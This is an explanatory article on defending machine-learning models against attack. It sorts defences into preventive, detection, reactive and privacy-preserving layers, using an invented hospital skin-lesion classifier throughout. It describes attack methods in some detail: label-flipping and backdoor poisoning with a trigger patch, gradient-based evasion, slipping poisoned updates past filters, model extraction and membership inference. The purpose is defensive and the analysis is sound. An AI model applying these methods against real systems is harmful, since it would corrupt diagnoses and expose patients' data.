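# Four layers of defence for machine learning: preventive, detection, reactive and privacy-preserving

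## Attacks on machine learning and the stages at which they strike

A machine-learning program sets its internal numbers, called parameters, by working through examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. They can corrupt the examples, feed the finished program inputs that fool it, or question it until its answers reveal what it learned from. Practitioners often sort the defences into four layers, whose value depends on the attack: preventive measures harden a system in advance, detection measures spot hostile data or queries, reactive measures limit the harm once an attack is discovered, and privacy-preserving measures restrict what outsiders can learn.

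*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It covers generative systems such as chatbots separately because they face some attacks of their own. The definitions below come mostly from its account of predictive systems, which take an input and return a label or a number.

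### An invented example: the skin-image classifier

Suppose several hospitals want a program that can tell from a photograph whether a mole is harmless or a melanoma. No hospital has enough photographs alone, and none is allowed to share its patients' photographs with the others, so they use federated learning. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital improves it on its own photographs and sends back the changes, and the server combines them. The hospitals then offer the program to clinics through a paid interface, which returns a diagnosis with a confidence score and receives 100,000 queries a day.

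Four parties want to attack the system. A fraudster alters photographs so that the system classifies harmless moles as melanoma and an insurer pays for their removal. A dishonest hospital poisons the training data. A rival company wants to copy the model to avoid the expense of developing its own. Somebody else, perhaps an employer, wants to find out whether a particular person was a patient.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

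Computer security specialists have long sorted harms into violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality. *SoK*, a 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, applied these categories to machine learning. An attack violates integrity when it makes the model produce outputs or behaviour the attacker chooses. It violates availability when it keeps legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or reaching the system. It violates confidentiality when it exposes the model's structure or parameters, or the data behind the model, such as patient records.

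Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme but call the third property "privacy", as most of the field does. That term can mislead, because it makes copying a classifier a privacy violation even if no patient's details leak. "Confidentiality" is a clearer term for the exposure of either the model or the data.

Integrity and availability are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because attackers often pursue both by the same means. A dishonest hospital that corrupts a lot of training data makes the diagnoses unreliable for everybody, which is a loss of availability. If it corrupts only a few well-chosen images, it changes just the diagnoses it cares about, which is a loss of integrity. An attacker with access only to the interface can also attack availability by sending inputs crafted to use as much computation as possible.

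### Data collection, training and testing

Poisoning means corrupting training data or training updates so that the resulting model misbehaves, and it can begin as early as data collection. The crudest method is label flipping. The dishonest hospital marks some melanomas as harmless and some harmless moles as melanoma, and the server cannot check the labels because it never receives the photographs.

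How much corruption does it take? Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kearns and Li. If an adversary can modify a fraction β of the training data, then reaching an error rate of ε requires

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

whatever the learning algorithm. For a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A hospital that supplied a tenth of the photographs would already be above it. But the bound concerns a worst-case adversary, and clumsy poisoning needs far more. In an experiment that the same survey describes, Biggio and colleagues flipped labels at random and had to flip about 40 percent of them to degrade a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Choosing the labels with care brought the number down.

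In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but does not control their labels. This suits malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software then assigns the label.

During training, the dishonest hospital can attack more directly by leaving its photographs alone and sending the server a doctored update, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants to degrade the whole model this way. Changing the model's output on a few chosen inputs can take fewer, because a compromised participant can boost its update so that it outweighs the honest ones.

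A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first such attack was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Our dishonest hospital might stick a blue dot beside the mole in some of its photographs and label every one of them melanoma. The trained model would then classify a photograph with a blue dot as melanoma and diagnose the others as usual. This violates integrity, and the attacker usually has to corrupt the training and later put the trigger into an input.

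Backdoors matter most at the testing stage, when developers measure the model on photographs that it has not seen. Poisoning that degrades the whole model shows up there as a fall in accuracy. A backdoor does not, because nobody put a blue dot in the test photographs. Targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for a handful of inputs, also slips through, unless one of those inputs happens to be in the test set. (In the NIST taxonomy "testing data" has another meaning, namely the inputs that a model receives after deployment.)

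### Deployment

Once clinics can query the classifier, the fraudster can get to work. Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the trained model gets it wrong, and the altered input is an adversarial example. The fraudster starts with a photograph x of a harmless mole, whose correct label is y, and looks for a small change δ such that the classifier f gives f(x + δ) ≠ y. With a copy of the model, calculus does the searching. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, which direction of change makes the answer worse. The fraudster moves the pixels a little in that direction, trims the result so that the total change stays small, and repeats. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step of this procedure as

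xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where α is the size of the step and Proj does the trimming. A thousand such steps is a normal number. The result violates integrity.

Researchers set a perturbation limit beforehand to define how much an attacker may change an input. Without one, the attacker could replace the image entirely, for example with a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, and the test would be pointless. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps the change to any single pixel, while a limit on the ℓ₂ norm caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 in many of its tests, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In an ordinary digital photograph, this lets each colour value shift by up to about eight levels out of 256, and the two pictures look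 the same to a person. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means little unless it is reported with both the attack and the limit.

Real fraudsters are not bound by such a limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients. The fraudster in our example might do the same. Robust accuracy at a small limit therefore measures resistance to one well-defined manipulation, which is useful to know but much narrower than resistance to fraud.

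In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's function by querying it and training a substitute on the answers, which violates the model's confidentiality. The rival company can pay for query access like any clinic. Vassilev and colleagues report proofs by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible and that even extracting a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive. I don't expect this to reassure the hospitals much, since the rival doesn't need a copy that agrees with the original on every input, and one that does about as well on photographs of skin will sell. The copy also makes other attacks easier, because its holder can run the gradient search on it and adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another.

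Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. One of the most widely used methods, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, exploits the fact that training lowers the loss on the training examples. The attacker submits the person's photograph, calculates the loss from the confidence score, and guesses that the photograph was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the right diagnosis, and the threshold is 0.1. A confidence of 99 percent gives a loss of 0.01, so the attacker guesses "patient". A confidence of 70 percent gives a loss of 0.36, so the guess is "not a patient". The test can mistake an easy photograph for a training example, because a model can be confident about pictures it never saw. Another approach needs more computation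 because it trains thousands of imitation models to learn how members and non-members differ, yet the two perform about equally well at low false alarm rates. Both require the attacker to have the photograph already. They reveal that its subject was a patient, which violates confidentiality.

Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of training records, here the photographs themselves. The evidence that it works against classifiers is more mixed. An early method, model inversion, produces an image typical of a class but cannot directly return an actual training picture. Balle and colleagues recovered individual records from a neural network, but they assumed an attacker who already had every other record in the training set. Haim and colleagues did not need that assumption, but they needed the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues partly attribute the success of such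 methods to the tendency of neural networks to memorise training examples. Reconstruction would be much harder for an attacker with access only to the paid interface.

### Updating

The hospitals will want to retrain the classifier as new photographs arrive, and each round gives attackers another chance to poison it. Nearly all the real incidents in the NIST taxonomy are of this kind. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down within a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In a third case, somebody submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to a sharing platform, and the malware service VirusTotal began to misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires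 control over training, but a system that keeps learning from what strangers send it gives them some of that control.

Updates can also weaken an attack. Most backdoors inserted through federated learning fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly, although a backdoor in the model's least-used parameters lasts longer.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacks differ in the access that they demand, and this decides which of the four parties can attempt them.

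| Attack | What the attacker must control | Stage | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, or a participant's updates | Data collection, training, updating | Availability if the whole model degrades, integrity if only chosen inputs are affected |
| Backdoor | Training data, updates or code, and later an input | Training, then deployment | Integrity |
| Evasion | An input | Deployment | Integrity |
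| Model extraction | Queries | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model |
| Membership inference | Queries, plus the record in question | Deployment | Confidentiality of the data |
| Data reconstruction | Queries, and for the stronger methods the parameters | Deployment | Confidentiality of the data |

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the parameters but not the training data. The fraudster and the rival are black-box attackers, but the dishonest hospital is not, because federated learning requires the server to send it the model.

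Black-box attackers can still estimate the gradient by watching how the confidence score changes as they alter the picture, and some methods need only the predicted label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries would be one percent of a day's traffic at the hospitals' interface. Owners also cannot count on the parameters staying secret. Papernot and colleagues give the example of models that companies compress and install on smartphones, where anyone with the skill can reverse-engineer them. However, researchers study white-box attacks mainly because a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge should also hold against one who knows less.

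### Adaptive attacks

An attacker may also know about the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Some defences that seemed effective when researchers tested them without adaptive attacks later failed against them.

Suppose the hospitals add a cleaning step g that rounds off the pixel values before the classifier f sees the photograph, so that the system computes f(g(x)). Rounding has no useful gradient, so the step-by-step search stalls and the defence looks strong. But g must change the picture very little to preserve the diagnosis, so an attacker can run the photograph through g as usual and then compute the gradient as though g were not there. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used this trick, along with others for randomised and very deep defences, on nine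 defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of the nine relied on unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part.

By 2020, researchers were running some form of adaptive test on nearly all new defences. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen published defences, most of which had passed such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original tests had usually reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general. They also accept that some of the techniques may have merit in another form.

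A simple way to spot a faulty test is to remove the perturbation limit, since the attack should then succeed every time. If it does not, the attack is at fault and its failures are not evidence for the defence. Passing this check proves little, though, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a single working attack is enough to refute a defence, so a defender has to show that none can work.

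These two studies concern evasion, but poisoners also adapt to defences. Many federated systems try to discard malicious updates before combining the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that motivated attackers get past such filters by including the filter's conditions as constraints when they compute their updates. For example, a dishonest hospital that knew how far an update could deviate before the server rejected it would send one that deviated slightly less.

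## What makes a defence preventive, detective, reactive or privacy-preserving

The update filter that a dishonest hospital can slip past is one of many defences the hospitals could install. We can classify these defences by when they act relative to the attack, what they act on, and whether they protect integrity, availability or confidentiality. A defence may act on data, the training procedure, the model's weights (also called parameters), queries or answers.

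A defender puts a preventive measure in place before an attack arrives. It makes the attack less likely to succeed without judging whether any given item is hostile. Adversarial training is the usual example. The hospitals would craft adversarial photographs themselves, label them correctly and train the classifier on them along with ordinary ones. This changes the training data and protects integrity.

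A detection measure checks whether a training record, a model or a query is hostile, and flags or refuses it if so. The update filter does this to the updates that hospitals send in. Because it sorts individual items, it can wrongly turn away an honest hospital, a mistake that adversarial training cannot make.

A reactive defence begins once somebody knows or suspects an attack has happened, and it limits, undoes or attributes the harm. The hospitals might remove the effect of poisoned photographs from the trained classifier, or gather evidence that a rival's product is a copy of it.

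A privacy-preserving measure limits what others can learn about training data or user inputs from the model or its computation. One example is secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the hospitals' updates to the server, not any individual update.

### Where the division comes from

The four-layer scheme has no obvious founding paper, but its parts are easy to find in older work. One part is the contrast between reactive and proactive security, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates with the history of spam. Early filters looked for words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added words typical of honest mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise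 to the images, and defenders trained classifiers on the visual features of spam images instead.

In a reactive race, each side studies the other's last move. Before the system goes into use, a proactive designer works out the likely attacks, simulates them and adds countermeasures. Biggio and Roli point out that reacting cannot stop previously unseen attacks, but say that in some applications it is more convenient and effective than a purely proactive approach.

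Their reactive defences are timely detection of attacks, frequent retraining, and checks by human experts on the classifier's decisions. Their proactive defences include robust learning methods and ways of hiding information from attackers, but also detection, since a designer can build a system from the start to reject inputs far from the training data or to detect probing. Sorting defences by whether they respond to past attacks or anticipate future ones therefore doesn't make detection a separate category.

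Information security practitioners divide controls into preventive, detective and corrective, such as a lock, an alarm and a backup. Mulgund, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Defense-in-Depth Model of Countermeasures against Adversarial AI Attacks*, sorted the published countermeasures for AI into these categories. They drew on defence in depth, the principle that a system should have several safeguards so that the failure of one is not fatal. They found that research concentrates on automated preventive and detective controls, and they called for more work on procedures and regulatory compliance. "Reactive" is a little broader than "corrective" because it includes responses that don't repair the damage, such as identifying the company that stole a model.

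Another approach is to follow a model through its life. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide that life into five stages according to what the defender has in hand:

- Before training, the defender controls the data and the choice of architecture.
- During training, the defender controls the procedure.
- After training, there is only a finished model, which may contain a backdoor, and perhaps a small set of clean data.
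- At deployment, the model sits on a device or platform where an attacker might tamper with its weights.
- At inference, when the model is answering queries, the defender controls only the inputs.

This scheme is the most useful one for identifying what a defence acts on. It also shows that this does not determine the defence's layer, because detection occurs at several stages. A detector can split a dataset into clean and suspicious records before training, check a whole model for a backdoor after training, or examine a single query at inference. Who can apply a defence depends on what it acts on. For the skin classifier, only the hospitals, one of which is dishonest, can screen the photographs for false labels.

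A defence's life-cycle stage is easy to confuse with its timing relative to an attack. Suppose the hospitals find a backdoor in the finished classifier and remove it a week before launch. The removal comes early in the life cycle, but it is reactive because the poisoning has already happened. A project that counts everything done before launch as prevention will overestimate how much prevention it has.

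Wu and colleagues name confidentiality among the things that attackers can compromise. Their catalogue covers defences against backdoors, weight tampering and adversarial examples, but has no entry for membership inference or model extraction. A scheme based on stages can include defences against these attacks, but nothing in it prompts anyone to add them.

The most recent of these schemes comes from research on semantic communication, wireless transmission that conveys the meaning a task needs instead of reproducing every symbol exactly. In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort AI defences into preventive ones, which developers apply before deployment, reactive ones, which operate while the system runs, and certifiable ones, which come with a formal guarantee. The first two categories are defined by timing, but the third is defined by the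 guarantee, regardless of when the defence acts. Zhang and colleagues accept that their categories are "not mutually exclusive". The four-layer scheme has no separate layer for certifiable defences, because a certificate describes how well a defence has been shown to work. It classifies them by timing and purpose instead.

Timing also affects how much a defence slows the running system. According to Zhang and colleagues, preventive defences add no overhead at run time, but their success depends on how well the developers anticipated the attack. A defence that operates at run time adds delay and computation. For the hospitals' 100,000 daily queries, a check that takes a tenth of a second per query would use nearly three hours of computing time each day.

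### Two meanings of "reactive"

The surveys disagree about what "reactive" means. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) applies it to a filter that identifies adversarial images before they reach the classifier. *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024) instead lists checking inputs for suspicious patterns as a proactive measure. It applies "reactive" to responses once attacks arise, such as machine unlearning, which removes the influence of poisoned data from the trained model.

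In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) define a reactive defender as one who improves the system in response to newly discovered attacks. They argue that most of the literature on defending against small perturbations is reactive, because researchers already know about these perturbations. They then drop the distinction and classify defences by position. "Guards" sit in front of the model and do not change it, while "defenses by design" change the model, its training data or its loss function.

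| Survey | A defence is reactive if it ... | Screening inputs for signs of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | counters past attacks | Detection appears on both lists |
| Serban and colleagues | responds to newly discovered attacks | A guard |
| Machado and colleagues | filters out adversarial images at the time of use | Reactive |
| Harbi and colleagues | responds to attacks as they arise | Proactive |
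| Zhang and colleagues | monitors the model in use and intervenes | Reactive |

From here on, "reactive" means action taken once an attack is known or suspected, the sense that Harbi and colleagues illustrate with unlearning. A filter at the time of use counts as detection. The choice of word matters when comparing findings across surveys. For example, Zhang and colleagues warn that reactive defences are often brittle against attackers who optimise against the detector, but this warning applies to detectors and is not evidence about whether unlearning works.

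The argument that Serban and colleagues make still needs an answer. If any defence against a published type of attack is reactive, then so are adversarial training and nearly everything else in the field, and the term no longer distinguishes between defences. This problem goes away if we classify a defence by whether it comes before or after an attack on the particular system, rather than the publication of the method. Hospitals that train on adversarial photographs before any fraudster has attacked their system are then acting preventively, even though adversarial examples are already well known.

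To decide when a defence acts, it also helps to ask what triggers it. A preventive measure runs whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and it treats every item alike. A detector may also run all the time, but what happens to an item depends on whether the detector flags it. A reactive measure takes effect only when somebody has reason to think that an attack has occurred, even if it was prepared in advance. For example, a nightly backup exists before any disaster, but people count it as a corrective control because it does nothing useful until somebody restores it.

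### Timing against property: the grid

The main objection to the four layers is that they sort defences by two different criteria. Preventive, detection and reactive measures differ in when they act, while privacy-preserving measures are set apart by what they protect. Secure aggregation, for example, is in place before any attack and also protects patients' photographs, so it could count as both preventive and privacy-preserving.

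This can do practical harm. The hospitals might list secure aggregation under both prevention and privacy, and report two layers of defence when they have one measure. They might also consider prevention covered because they have done adversarial training, and not notice that nothing prevents their model from leaking its training data.

The objection is correct, and the layers are not exclusive. Recording timing and property separately solves this and gives a grid, filled in here with examples for the skin classifier.

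| | Integrity or availability | Confidentiality of the model | Confidentiality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventive** | Adversarial training | Returning a diagnosis without a confidence score | Secure aggregation |
| **Detection** | Refusing suspicious updates or photographs | Blocking accounts whose queries look like extraction | Blocking accounts whose queries look like membership tests |
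| **Reactive** | Unlearning poisoned photographs | Checking a suspected copy for the owner's watermark | Withdrawing a model that leaks patient records |

Measures in the right-hand column belong to the privacy-preserving layer, and all others belong to the layer of their row. Secure aggregation is preventive in timing and privacy-preserving in purpose, but it occupies one cell, so it counts only once.

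Model extraction falls outside the privacy-preserving layer on this definition, because stealing a classifier causes a commercial loss but need not reveal anything about a patient. Other writers classify attacks differently. Biggio and Roli, for instance, treat obtaining private information about the system, its users or its data as a single kind of violation.

One reason to keep privacy-preserving defence as a fourth layer is that the defences in the right-hand column are spread unevenly across the three rows. The simplest membership test is hard to detect because it needs only one query with an unaltered photograph, which looks just like a query from a clinic. Reacting helps little more, because an employer who has learned who was a patient still knows it after the model is withdrawn. Developers therefore have to protect the data mostly with measures put in place beforehand, since few options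 remain after a leak.

Another reason is that the data column needs its own measurements, because robust accuracy doesn't measure leakage. A classifier could diagnose every manipulated photograph correctly and still let an employer work out whose data was in the training set.

Some measures occupy more than one cell. If the interface stops returning confidence scores, the rival gets less information from each query, and the employer and the fraudster lose the scores that their simplest attacks rely on. This hinders all three attacks without stopping any of them. Biggio and Roli would class it as security by obscurity, their term for proactive defences that work by hiding information from the attacker.

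### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

European law arrives at a similar structure. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, deals with the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires that the technical solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks. It goes on to list them: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. ("Model poisoning" in the Act means manipulating pre-trained components, whereas Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for doctored updates in federated learning.)

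The verbs in this sentence correspond roughly to the rows of the grid, with "respond to" and "resolve" both falling in the reactive row. Confidentiality appears in the list of attacks, not among the verbs. Read literally, the paragraph requires a provider to consider prevention, detection and response for confidentiality attacks as well as for poisoning and evasion, which amounts to going through the grid cell by cell. But a provider could argue that "where appropriate" allows a cell to stay empty, and the paragraph does not specify any technique or how strong a defence must be.

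No provider has to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU product legislation covers, including medical devices. The previous date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

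The skin classifier would presumably be a medical device, so the later date would apply. If the hospitals put it on the market before that date, it would come under the Act only if they significantly changed its design afterwards.

### Hard cases

Some measures seem to fit two layers or none, and they are a better test of the definitions than adversarial training is.

Differentially private training adds random noise to the training procedure so that including or excluding one patient's record changes the probability of any result by only a bounded amount. It is preventive in timing because it runs whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and it belongs to the privacy-preserving layer, alongside secure aggregation, because it protects the data.

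The bound applies to poisoned records as well as honest ones, so the measure also gives integrity some protection. In the strictest form of the guarantee, where δ is zero, one added record can raise the probability of a given result by a factor of at most e^ε, and k added records by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7 for one poisoned photograph and about 22,000 for ten, which is too large to guarantee much. The guarantee would be even weaker against a hospital that poisons hundreds of photographs. The measure may still weaken the attack in practice, but it is classed as privacy-preserving because its main purpose is privacy.

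Defences that clean every input are harder to place, and they fall under different categories in different surveys. For example, a server might slightly smooth each photograph before classifying it. This happens while the model is in use, possibly during an attack. Zhang and colleagues put input transformations under reactive defences. Serban and colleagues put them under guards, alongside detectors. Wu and colleagues separate them from detectors, although both belong to the inference stage.

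Machado and colleagues divide such methods in the most helpful way. They class randomly resizing and padding every image before classification as proactive, and feature squeezing as reactive. Feature squeezing makes simplified versions of an image, compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the simplified versions, and discards the image if the outputs differ too much. In the four-layer scheme, resizing or smoothing every image is preventive because it treats all images alike, while feature squeezing is detection because it determines whether each image should be discarded.

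Some systems clean only the images they have already judged to be adversarial. In ReabsNet, which Machado and colleagues also describe, a detector sends suspicious images to be modified until they pass its check. This is a detection defence, but it cleans suspicious images instead of rejecting them.

A watermark is a secret mark that an owner builds into a model to recognise copies of it. Like the backup, it is a reactive measure that needs preparation. The hospitals would have to embed it before the rival sends its first query, but it does not make copying any harder, and it is used only when somebody suspects that a competing product is a copy and tests for it. It protects the model's confidentiality only weakly, by helping the owner to assign blame afterwards. It may also deter a rival who knows about it.

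Wu and colleagues describe a similar-sounding measure, in which the defender generates a signature of a deployed model and later checks it to find out whether anyone has altered the weights. This is detection, because the check tests the defender's own model and can run routinely, without prior suspicion. It also protects the model's integrity and does not address theft.

The older schemes are most instructive about retraining on recent attacks. Biggio and Roli count frequent retraining as reactive. They suggest collecting new attacks with honeypots, online services left vulnerable on purpose, and adding them to the training data. Yet they list a very similar procedure among the proactive defences. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier on attacks they had simulated. The two procedures involve much the same computation and differ in whether the attacks were collected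 or simulated.

If the hospitals retrain because they have found a fraudster's photographs in last month's queries, the retraining is reactive. The new model will probably resist similar photographs next month, and it is normal for a reactive measure to have such a preventive effect. Classifying measures by what triggered them avoids putting nearly every repair in two categories, as classifying them by their effects would. Routine retraining on new patients' photographs, with no attack in mind, is maintenance rather than a defence.

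Finally, a patient may ask the hospitals to delete her record. Deleting the photograph from the files leaves its influence in the trained classifier, so the hospitals might turn to machine unlearning, which Harbi and colleagues give as their example of a reactive defence. Here, though, the hospitals would use it in response to a patient's request, not an attack, to limit what others could learn about her from the model. It therefore belongs to the privacy-preserving layer, and it is also preventive with respect to any future membership test.

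If the hospitals unlearn a poisoner's photographs, the same technique is reactive and protects integrity. The layer depends on why they are using it, so a list that assigned each technique to a single layer would get one of the two cases wrong. A patient might also ask for deletion because she has heard that the model leaks. The unlearning is then reactive in timing, because it responds to a known or suspected attack, but it still protects the data. It can reduce what later queries reveal about her, but not what somebody has already found out.

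## Preventive defences, which harden a model in advance

Adversarial training is the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences against adversarial examples, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make the loss small on average over the training examples. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within the perturbation limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, express this as a minimum over a maximum:

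min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over pairs of an image x and its correct label y, L is the loss, fθ is the model with parameters θ, and S is the set of permitted changes. In their experiments, S contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8/255.

The inner maximisation is the fraudster's problem, and training solves it approximately with the same step-by-step gradient search. For each batch of images, the training program starts from a random change within the limit and takes ten steps. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient to move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the usual trimming.

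If a pixel value is already 7/255 above the original and the sign is positive, the next step raises the difference to 9/255 and clipping reduces it to 8/255. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of the permitted range (−8/255 to +8/255), so each value can reach either end from any random start.

The outer minimisation is then an ordinary training update on the altered images, with their correct labels. After the update, the search starts again on the next batch, because the changes that caused the largest errors under the old parameters may not cause errors under the new ones. Training the skin classifier on a fixed set of adversarial photographs would protect it much less, since it could learn those photographs and stay vulnerable to others. Bartoldson and colleagues also use a loss that combines performance on ordinary and altered images,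 so a developer can trade one against the other.

A ten-step search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. If it finds only mild changes, the model trains only on those, and the remaining weakness goes unnoticed until someone runs a stronger attack on the finished model.

The search makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Taking one step instead of ten requires much less computation, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model keeps its accuracy on ordinary images while its robust accuracy falls to almost nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. At a limit of 12/255, two fast training methods produced models that classified 80 and 62 percent of ordinary images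 correctly but none under attack. Two other methods kept robust accuracies of 30 and 32 percent. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have chosen the 80 percent model, which had no robustness.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published models by robust accuracy under a common test, AutoAttack, which is a suite of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. Besides CIFAR-10, it uses ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with a tighter limit of 4/255. The best figures below come from its tables. The 2017 result comes from an early copy of *RobustBench* and belongs to Madry and colleagues, who established the many-step form of adversarial training.

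| Dataset and limit | Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best CIFAR-10 model. It misclassifies about 6 percent of the images without any attack, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model can make it misclassify about another 20 percent, down from 43 percent for the 2017 model.

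The record may be slightly out of date. The tables contain no model newer than 2024, which could mean that nobody has beaten the record or that people have stopped submitting models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel credits a different model, MeanSparse, with 75.28 percent, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10 percent. A stronger attack might explain the difference, since Croce and colleagues accept outside evaluations that lower a model's score.

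Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure on ImageNet, 71.54 percent under AutoAttack, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. That figure is directly comparable with 59.68 percent only if both tests used the same perturbation limit.

Much of the progress has come from larger models. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. A 2023 survey of defences by Wu and colleagues also reports that wider and deeper networks resist attacks better, but the studies it covers disagree about whether vision transformers, a newer design, outperform older convolutional networks.

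Training data has grown as well. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images that other models had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, question part of the resulting gains, because such images can closely resemble those in the test set and may inflate the scores. If so, models would be less robust on photographs from a new source than the leaderboard suggests.

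Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more computing power could take this approach. They trained models of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated. The curves level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best model took over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and can only be rough.

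A small study with human volunteers partly explains the plateau. They also scored only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because the attack, even within a limit of 8/255, had sometimes changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The usual assumption that people see no difference holds better for ordinary photographs than for images 32 pixels wide, so a model that failed on the remaining tenth would not necessarily be at fault.

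### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

According to the table, the best CIFAR-10 model loses about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy compared with ordinary training, and the best ImageNet model gains two. Both comparisons make adversarial training look better than it is, because the robust models are much larger than the ordinary models they are compared with.

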